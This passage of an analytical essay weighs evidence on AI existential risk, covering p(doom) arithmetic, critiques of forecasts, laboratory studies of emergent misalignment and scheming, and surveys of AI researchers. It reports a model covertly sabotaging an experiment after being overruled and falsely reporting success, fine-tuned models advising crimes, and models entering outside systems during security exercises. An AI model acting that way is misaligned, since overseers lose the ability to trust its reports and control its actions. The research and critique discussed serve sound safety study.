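The paper offers this as a possibility and does not show that a simple model could never meet the conditions. Even a proof of the hypothesis would not show that AI will kill anyone, because the hypothesis concerns goals pursued without limit, and perhaps no real system will come close to that. More hopefully, the paper suggests dividing the question into smaller ones that simpler models can handle. Engineers similarly test a wing and an engine separately, though they also need to know how the two affect each other.

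### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They describe four stories in which humanity survives, and only one of them needs to come true.

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and nobody manages to build AI that powerful.
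- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: powerful AI arrives, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

"Destroy" here means extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The results apply to a period of a few thousand years, so they are not comparable with Hubinger's estimate for the next decade.

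Cappelen and colleagues find a serious difficulty in each story. Enormous amounts of money and talent are going into removing technical barriers, and even if AI systems never become more intelligent than people, millions of them might be dangerous enough to threaten humanity. A ban is hard to achieve because each competitor gains by continuing to develop AI. A shocking accident might build support for a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster helped to end airship travel, but cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. Alignment faces commercial pressure, because if a company builds an AI that is indifferent to humanity and leaves for outer space, its engineers will build another that stays. Oversight has to keep working for a very long time, and a safeguard with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

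This framing requires optimists to explain how humanity will survive, when they would usually just criticise stories about how it dies. It can also show more precisely where an objection fits. Marcus's complaint that nobody has explained how a hostile AI would kill everyone is a version of the technical plateau, because Cappelen and colleagues count a system as extremely powerful only if it could threaten humanity's survival.

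To calculate p(doom), they multiply the chances that each story fails:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails, given that failure) × P(alignment fails, given both failures) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

If each of the four has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. The table includes some views that Cappelen and colleagues consider in which the four chances differ.

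| Type of person | Technical plateau fails | Ban fails | Alignment fails | Oversight fails | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 90% | 80% | 50% | 60% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 65.6% |

Small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the outcome. The pessimist's probability for each failure is less than twice the moderate optimist's, but the pessimist's probability of doom is more than ten times as high. Two people who put the chance of failure at 50% and 60% for each of four steps would put the chance of doom at 6% and 13%. The wide spread of expert estimates could therefore come from many ordinary differences of opinion.

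Extreme estimates still require a lot of confidence. The strong optimist gets LeCun's figure of 0.01% by giving every layer of protection a 90% chance of working, though someone could also reach it by being almost certain that a single layer will work. Yampolskiy's 99% requires an average failure rate of about 99.75% per layer.

### Whether the steps can be separated

Each probability in the formula after the first takes the earlier failures into account, so the formula does not assume that the layers fail independently. But people who fill in the numbers may forget to make that adjustment. Suppose there are four layers, and the world is equally likely to turn out careful or reckless about AI. Each layer has a 20% chance of failing in a careful world and an 80% chance in a reckless one. Averaged over the two worlds, each layer has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying those figures gives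 a 6.25% chance that all four fail. The right answer is about 21%, because the first failure is a sign that the world is reckless and that the other layers will probably fail too.

One layer of safety can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody feels the need to ban stronger AI, and in 2040 a system that can bypass the technology destroys humanity. The successful oversight in 2030 prevented the shock that might have led to a ban. The formula needs one number for oversight and another for a ban, and both are hard to estimate when each layer keeps affecting the other for decades. The formula is a good way to organise a person's thoughts, but nobody could fill it in by asking a different specialist for each number.

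Another problem, Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, is that averages mislead when people multiply very uncertain conditional probabilities. Suppose that each of the four layers is either solid, with a 5% chance of failing, or flimsy, with a 95% chance, and that nobody knows which. The average risk of doom is again 6.25%. But the risk is below 5% in fifteen of the sixteen possible combinations of solid and flimsy layers, and 81% in the one where all four are flimsy. Bates calculates that the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is under 3%.

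Someone who has to decide today can't assume they live in one of the fifteen lucky worlds, so the average still matters. But the example also shows the value of finding out whether the layers are solid, since learning that just one was would lower the average risk from 6.25% to 0.6%.

### Whether anyone can justify a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the numbers people put into such formulas are guesses. If two strangers told you there was an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, you would ask for their evidence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor consider three kinds of evidence a forecaster could offer for a p(doom).

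The first basis for estimating risk is past frequencies. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but we can't infer from any of them whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Theory sometimes makes up for a lack of precedents. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact cause agriculture to collapse worldwide, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics, with some data from nuclear tests, to work out how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to cause such a collapse. There is no similar theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the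 brain, but these estimates rest on shaky assumptions and don't address whether people could control such an AI.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". An excellent forecasting record is almost no evidence of skill with very rare events, so it gives little reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained estimates of them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who always gives the true probability and a rival who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method and around a trillion with another.

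Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that AI researchers' estimates of the risk are too high, since people tend to enter the field because they believe that AI will change the world. They hold that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that the burden of proof is therefore on those who want restrictions. They do want governments to act, but through policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

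A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. It is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Letting companies carry on is also a decision, and anyone who defends it as safe is relying on a probability, even if they never state one. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance of doing so if the plateaus fail, in order to keep the probability of doom at or below 5%.

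Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government doesn't need an estimate of the risk to leave people alone, just as a jury can acquit someone without believing they are innocent. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. How large a risk must be to justify a burdensome precaution is a separate question.

They are right that a p(doom) of 10% is not a measurement and that a government shouldn't treat it as one. Their argument is weaker against the claim that the risk is too high to ignore, because that claim can be based on inspection, like the judgment about the cracked bridge.

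### Misbehaviour in the laboratory

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for it elsewhere. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with good and bad answers. They fine-tuned copies of the model on one set of answers at a time, then asked each copy 44 other questions. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting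 money. Copies trained on good advice showed no such change, so the bad advice was the cause, not fine-tuning in general. Subtly bad advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice.

Other models show the effect too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions bring out much worse answers than others, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict which ones.

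Wang and colleagues also found a likely explanation. GPT-4o has a pattern of activity associated with toxic characters in its training text. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies behave better. Fine-tuning a model on bad car repair advice can apparently make it act like those characters.

This is alarming because it suggests that developers don't fully understand what their training teaches. But the same study found that about 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, and that ordinary data written by people rarely produced it. When the team trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, they saw no broad misalignment, although the models became more inclined to deceive and to sabotage oversight.

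Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful behavior in models that nobody had deliberately made to misbehave. In one of the simulations in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, an AI system works as a researcher at a fictional version of an AI company. Its managers have overruled its objection to an experiment that it thinks would take away a model's ability to withdraw consent. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times with each of twelve models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its runs. In one of them, it replaced the crucial data with zeros, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted this only when a manager asked very specific questions. One other model acted covertly in a single run. The remaining ten never did so in 200 runs, though many of them interfered openly and told their team.

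With only 20 runs per model, the true rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro in this scenario could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters, and a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs might still commit it one time in ten. The comparison between models is weaker still, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and had adjusted the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of them work at Anthropic, a competitor of Google, but they published all 240 transcripts so that others can check the results.

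The model may also have sabotaged the work because the situation looked like a test that called for sabotage. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the work in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight. The similar rates suggest that suspicion of a test did not cause the sabotage, but there are too few runs to rule out that it did, and a model may treat a situation as a test without writing that it might be one.

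### The lesson of the chimpanzees

In the 1970s several scientists believed that they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", which enchanted people. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, did with its trainers, and found that they had been giving it unconscious cues. Without them, Nim mostly repeated signs until someone gave it food. Its longest sentence began "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange" and continued in the same way.

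Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that studies of AI "scheming" repeat these mistakes. They define scheming as an AI covertly and strategically pursuing goals its makers don't want it to have. They think scheming is possible and worth worrying about, but they criticize the evidence for it on four grounds.

Many claims depend on anecdotes. In a famous one from 2023, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

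Studies also tend to lack a proper comparison. One study of whether models cheat at chess counted some unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when they may just have been bad moves. In another, researchers told a model to give wrong answers about dangerous subjects, and it did. They took this as a warning that models may hide their abilities, but the result is equally consistent with the model following instructions.

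The third criticism is that nobody has said clearly what would count as scheming. A model told to finish its work at all costs and also to shut itself down may do either, and it sounds sinister if the model ignores the shutdown command. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might be equally inconsistent, which nobody would call a threat to humanity.

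Finally, researchers write that models "pretend" or are "willing" to do harm, which suggests human intentions. A model may produce harmful behavior without such intentions, just as an actor can play a convincing gangster without being violent offstage. Summerfield and colleagues add that most of these papers come from a small, close-knit group of people who already expect superintelligence soon. In Goldman's terms, each new paper from the group adds less evidence than it seems to.

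These criticisms apply less to the work on emergent misalignment than to the sabotage simulation. Summerfield and colleagues praise Betley's study for testing carefully how far the bad behaviour spreads, and Wang and colleagues compared good advice with bad. In the sabotage simulation, Lynch and colleagues counted how often each behaviour occurred, which addresses the criticism about anecdotes. But they also wrote the story, including the part in which the AI has already objected to the experiment, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been continuing the role they wrote for it.

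The actor comparison has a weakness. An actor's gun is a prop, but an AI agent may have real access to a company's computers. If it deletes a file, the file is gone whether the agent "meant" to delete it or was playing a role. In reply to a similar objection, Summerfield and colleagues argue that a capable but obedient system is much less dangerous than one with harmful tendencies, because people can tell the obedient system what to do. That is reassuring about a model that misbehaves only on instruction, but not about one that falls into a role by accident.

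They also admit that the comparison with apes fails in one respect. Chimpanzees were no better at language in 1980 than in 1970, whereas AI models improve every few months, so a weak result today could be the early form of a strong one. But they refuse to lower the standard of evidence just because the stakes are high. People can take precautions against a danger without convincing themselves that they already see signs of it.

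### From misbehaviour to extinction

Even if all these experiments are sound, the misbehaviour they found is an existential threat only if it also occurs in real use and persists in far more capable systems despite developers' attempts to remove it. Those systems must also be able to do irreversible harm on a huge scale, and people must fail to stop them in time. In terms of the survival stories, the experiments are mainly evidence about alignment and, to a lesser extent, oversight. They provide no evidence about whether progress will stall or whether governments will agree on a ban.

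There is now some evidence for the first link. Anthropic (2026) describes four incidents in which its models got into real outside computer systems during security exercises. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, but its pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. The incidents count against the view that misbehaviour occurs only in contrived scenarios. They also suggest that the most immediate danger is a system that pursues its task recklessly, rather than one that plots against humanity.

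The later steps in the case for existential risk rest mostly on argument. Asteroid researchers can estimate how often large impacts happen from how often small ones do, because they know how frequency declines with size. Nobody knows of a similar relationship for AI, so researchers can't use a hundred cases of sabotaged files to estimate the chance that civilisation will be lost.

Laboratory results also do little to settle the dispute because both sides could have predicted them. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 10% chance that misalignment will defeat every attempt to repair it. Suppose also that such results were 95% likely if that is true, and 60% likely if misalignment is a fixable engineering problem, because new technology usually goes wrong at first. The onlooker should then move from 10% to about 15%. A finding that only one side expected would change the estimate much more.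 The most informative experiments may be those that try to repair a model and then check whether the repair lasts as models become more capable.

Current tests give good support to the narrow claim that developers can't reliably control what their systems learn. Judging the risk "too high to ignore" would require that finding, among others. The tests are much too weak to show that existential catastrophe is likely.

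### What would change people's minds

Some people have said what evidence would change their minds about the threat, and forecasting panels have searched more systematically for questions whose answers would do so. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a forecast on the prediction website Metaculus that gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They write that if they believed it, they would agree that managing the transition to human-level AI safely should be a global priority. They didn't believe it because the question defined parity by results in university exams, which they consider a poor guide even to whether AI can replace workers. They would give more weight to measurements of how AI changes people's jobs or affects the economy. They also accept that risk estimates could in theory become reliable enough to use, though they don't expect this to happen soon.

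Summerfield and colleagues would want to see models behave harmfully without instruction or incentive, and to see this recur across models and situations when researchers compare it with a proper control. They would be considerably more worried by a model that formed malign goals by itself than by one that followed a sinister script.

Lynch and colleagues write that how much a disturbing transcript matters depends on whether the situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. If either answer is no, the transcript should worry people less. Cappelen and colleagues ask optimists to answer their objections to each survival story separately, so a convincing technical barrier or a ban that could last would lower their estimate of the risk. Christiano warns about building superintelligence without better alignment methods, so such methods ought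 to reassure him if they work on systems more capable than their makers.

Narayanan and Kapoor would revise their views given evidence about how capable AI has become, and Christiano would revise his given evidence about how well people can control it. Their views would probably move closer together if, over a few years, AI grew much more capable but no easier to control.

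## Surveys of AI researchers

Most AI researchers have never published a p(doom), and the estimates in newspapers come from a few dozen people who chose to give one. Learning what the rest of the field thinks requires asking thousands of researchers the same questions and getting enough replies.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the most quoted result, a median estimate of 5%. In October 2023 the team, most of whom worked for the research organisation AI Impacts, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They offered payment and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In total, 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those contacted.

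The team asked all respondents to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then say how likely the long-run results were to be good or bad. Human extinction was the example of an "extremely bad" result. Near the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three randomly chosen questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

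| What the researchers had to estimate | Median answer |
|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, once machines can do every task | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |

Researchers put the chance that humanity loses control of AI and is wiped out as a result at 10%, but the chance that AI advances in general end humanity at 5%. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the groups were selected at random and should have been alike. A disaster is probably easier to imagine when the question names a cause.

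The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded. News reports of "more than a third" and "more than half" could therefore both be accurate.

The wording of the questions changed the forecasts even more. Researchers asked to name a year gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at everything within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point 34 years away. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines that can do every human task, but not until 2116 for machines that can do every human job, even though a job is little more than a set of tasks.

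These estimates are too rough for the difference between 5% and 10% to mean much. But the median was far from both LeCun's 0.01% and Yampolskiy's 99%, however the question was worded.

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

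### Whether the questions presuppose the threat

Dietterich, who declined to take part, complained to Scientific American that some of the questions made people assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher believes. A researcher might give such machines a 20% chance of ever existing and a 5% chance of causing disaster if they do. That researcher's overall estimate would be 1%, but the survey would record 5%.

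This objection is fair for the question that everyone answered, but it doesn't apply to the one about future AI advances, which contained no such assumption and still had a median of 5%. The assumption could have affected those answers indirectly, because people reached that question after pages of others about superhuman machines and may have had their earlier answers in mind.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. That is a weakness, but specifying a mechanism might not lower the estimates, as a sceptic would expect it to. The question about losing control came closest to naming a mechanism, and it got the highest estimates.

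Dietterich also doubts that most people who answer such surveys do "a careful risk analysis". Grace and colleagues similarly warn that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace recommends treating the answers as rough estimates, but argues that they are enough to refute what people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If true, that claim would be a strong reason for the public to relax.

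### The researchers who did not answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried may never have opened the survey. Among those who responded, 38% put the risk at 10% or more. If only half that share of the nonrespondents, 19%, would do the same, the figure for everyone contacted would be about 22%. That is a much smaller minority, but still more than 4,000 of the 20,000 people.

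AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that the bias is small. The invitation didn't mention risk, so few people could have known to avoid the topic. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them would have put the risk at zero, more than 40% of the people who looked would still have put it at 5% or more. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the figure can't be explained by safety campaigners rushing to take part.

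We don't know what people who never opened the email thought, but they differed from the respondents in some known ways. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from an Asian university were less likely to answer, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate probably reduced the median a little. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part.

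Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was among those who ignored the invitation to the AI Impacts survey. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work, and that she suspected such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. She also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

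Other critics object that AI Impacts has received some of its funding from backers of effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. In Miller's example of passive smoking, tobacco money was a reason to distrust the whole consensus, but AI Impacts' funding is only a reason to read its survey questions closely. Anyone can do that, and the most serious faults in the questions are visible without knowing who funded the work.

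### Naming a worry and estimating a risk

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London think that AI Impacts asked the wrong kind of question. They believe that demanding probabilities from researchers treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

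The survey was emailed in June and July 2024 to 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, with no payment offered. The final sample of 4,260 is about 4% of those invited. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Of the 3,718 who answered the open question, only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer at 10.6%, followed by other misuse, misinformation and job losses.

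This result is compatible with a median of 5% because the two measure different things. Every AI researcher could put the risk of extinction at 5% without any of them naming it as their greatest worry. Similarly, if homeowners were asked what most worries them about their house, they would mention damp, the roof or the mortgage, and hardly any would say fire. If asked for the chance of a serious fire over the next fifty years, many of them might say 5%. Both answers would be sincere, and nobody would cancel their fire insurance just because only 3% had named fire as their greatest worry.

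There is still some tension between the results. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, a harm that misinformation could hardly match. If researchers meant their 5% literally and ranked their worries by expected harm, nearly all of them would have named extinction. Perhaps people don't rank their worries that way. Or perhaps some researchers write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out", and would as readily have written 0.1%. AI Impacts also discusses this objection. Asking the same researchers both questions would help show which explanation is right.

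The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading thousands of answers and sorting most of them by hand. The team counted four other categories separately: "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, since one answer could belong to several categories. That would be more than any single worry on the list, but only about half the share that mentioned some form of misuse.

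Misuse is also a vague category. Karanam notes that few respondents who named it described a particular case, so one who wrote "bad actors" may have meant engineered viruses or fake invoices. She accepts that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", but still thinks fears of extinction are a small part of what worries the field.

Of the respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, is inevitable. About 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were five times as likely as those who agreed to worry most about hype. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.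 Researchers can consistently think both that AGI is inevitable and that scaling is unlikely to produce it if they expect somebody to find a better method.

The London and AI Impacts surveys found fairly similar views on how AI's benefits compare with its risks. In the London sample, 87% thought the benefits outweigh or match the risks, and 9% thought the risks outweigh the benefits. Researchers who see a favourable balance may still consider the risks large. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits.

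### Whether unfamiliar ideas explain low concern

To find out why researchers disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a single large conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster see AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

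The clusters are looser than their labels suggest. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.3, one belief accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. Many people must hold some beliefs from each cluster. Of the respondents, 51% expected self-preservation to emerge, while only 35% thought that people could always turn a misbehaving AI off and 37% that future AIs would be mere tools.

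Field blames much of the scepticism on unfamiliarity with ideas such as instrumental convergence, which only 21% of respondents knew fairly well or well. (Field's abstract wrongly says that only 21% had "heard of" it, since 37% knew at least a little about it.) Respondents who knew it best were less likely to say that others overstate the risks.

That correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the differences in opinion. Familiarity with "the AI alignment problem", which far more people had heard of, had a correlation of only −0.10. The few safety researchers in the sample could have produced much of these weak correlations, because they knew the theory best and disagreed most strongly that people overstate the risks. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), they averaged 1.6, while academics averaged 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. The safety researchers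 may have studied the theory because they were already worried. Recalculating the correlations without them would show how strong the relationship is among the other respondents.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Afterwards people were slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the most dramatic warning had much the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people got far enough for their answers to be used, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The passages also took only five minutes to read, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of knowing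 the literature.

The AI Impacts survey, which covered far more people, can be used to check whether unfamiliarity makes researchers complacent. If it did, those who had hardly thought about the subject should have given a lower estimate of the risk than the rest, but both groups gave 5%. Better explanations might still help researchers argue about the same thing, but there is little reason to expect agreement to follow.

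### Safety leaders and company insiders

Before the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering in February 2026, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 who agreed to have their answers published were all leaders or prominent thinkers in work on such risks. Their median answer was 25%, with a range from 5% to 95%.

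That is five times the 2023 median, but safety researchers are a self-selected group, and these had also been invited. The lowest answer at the summit was as high as the typical answer among AI authors. The question was also broad enough to cover very different outcomes. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% and attributed most of the risk to disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

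The safety leaders also disagreed about how AI might cause a disaster. Almost three quarters wanted their community to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the leaders slightly favoured spending less on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected AGI soonest wanted to spend more.

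The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* are also a self-selected group, which Epoch compares to junior AI professionals with views common in the safety community. Three quarters of the forecasters gave a chance of more than 10% to extremely bad outcomes from machines that outperform people at everything. Between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a chance of at least 10% to outcomes of that kind.

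Researchers' views also seem to differ depending on whether they work at a leading company. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. They asked about AI systems that do AI research and might design better systems, which would then design even better ones. Twenty of the 25 identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

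The interviewers found seven of the interviewees by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", and eight more at workshops on related topics, so these fifteen were probably more likely than other researchers to take the idea seriously. A severe risk is also not necessarily an existential one. Most of the interviewees feared that automated research would make other dangers arrive faster, and six worried about one company or country gaining too much power. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey of a much broader group, the median researcher thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

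The interviews are more useful for explaining why researchers at companies and universities disagree. Every interviewee from the leading companies said that colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself, and most saw a clear path to it. Academics were more sceptical. One interviewee said that insiders remember what the systems were like two years ago and all the arguments that progress would stop, which turned out to be wrong. This suggests that insiders are better informed. But other interviewees pointed out that true believers leave universities to join the companies, and that companies have investors to impress.

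Social pressure may distort opinion both at the companies and in academia. Company leaders encourage talk of an intelligence explosion, while an academic who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviewees also said that their colleagues tended to think as they did. Eleven people who work or have worked at the same few companies therefore provide less evidence than eleven who reached their opinions independently, as the example of Condorcet's judges illustrates. Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus.

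A professor in China reported that people there consider an intelligence explosion impossible or years away. But in the larger survey, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected human-level machines sooner than those from North America. Hundreds of survey answers are stronger evidence than one professor's impression, although researchers who publish at international conferences may not think like the people who reply to the professor on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

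### Which of the four claims has a majority

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect a result.

| Study | When | Who answered | Share of those invited | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | 15% | Median of 5% for extinction or similar, or 10% in one wording |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 4% | 3.4% name existential risk as their greatest worry |
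| Field | Published January 2025 | 111 researchers, engineers and students | 10% | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 researchers, many of them specialists in the subject | 14% | 20 rank automated AI research among the most severe risks |
| Summit on Existential Security | February 2026 | 59 leaders in work on existential risk | Not comparable | Median of 25% for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 |

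Most of the AI researchers who answered think AI could cause an existential catastrophe. At least half of them gave it a probability of 5% or more, so they consider it possible.

Most researchers probably also agree that the risk is too high to ignore, but none of these studies tested that claim in those words. A 5% chance of extinction supports it only if 5% is too much, as most people would say it is. Grace and colleagues also found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserves a higher priority, and most of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Both results support the claim less strongly than they seem to, because "risks" can include misinformation and a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction.

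No majority in any of these groups considers an existential catastrophe likely, and fewer still are nearly certain of one. Even at the summit, only about a quarter of the answers were 50% or higher.

In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers questioned in a survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The significance of this result depends on who answered and which options they had. Researchers could also support this policy out of concern for jobs or democracy while thinking extinction absurd. And opinion may not have changed, since about half of the respondents in Field's earlier survey already did not want AGI soon. In that survey, 42% wanted it "eventually, but not soon" and another 7% never wanted it.

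Some policy writers say there is a "broad consensus" among experts about the danger. Field uses the phrase for the 77% who want researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is reasonable for that sample. But Field also uses it for the 57% who think some AIs may deserve moral consideration, which isn't a consensus in any useful sense. For existential risk, the phrase is fair only if it means that many researchers take the possibility seriously, not that they expect disaster or agree on how large the risk is.

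*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which supports strict limits on AI, proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks of AI and how to deal with them. It predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority", but also that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent, and faster if the experts talk to each other.

The AI Impacts surveys show little sign of such convergence up to 2023. The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016 and 5% again in 2023, the year after ChatGPT was released. Their views of the danger apparently did not change, even though they brought forward their forecast for machines that can do everything by 13 years between 2022 and 2023 alone.

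## Forecasting panels and structured disagreement

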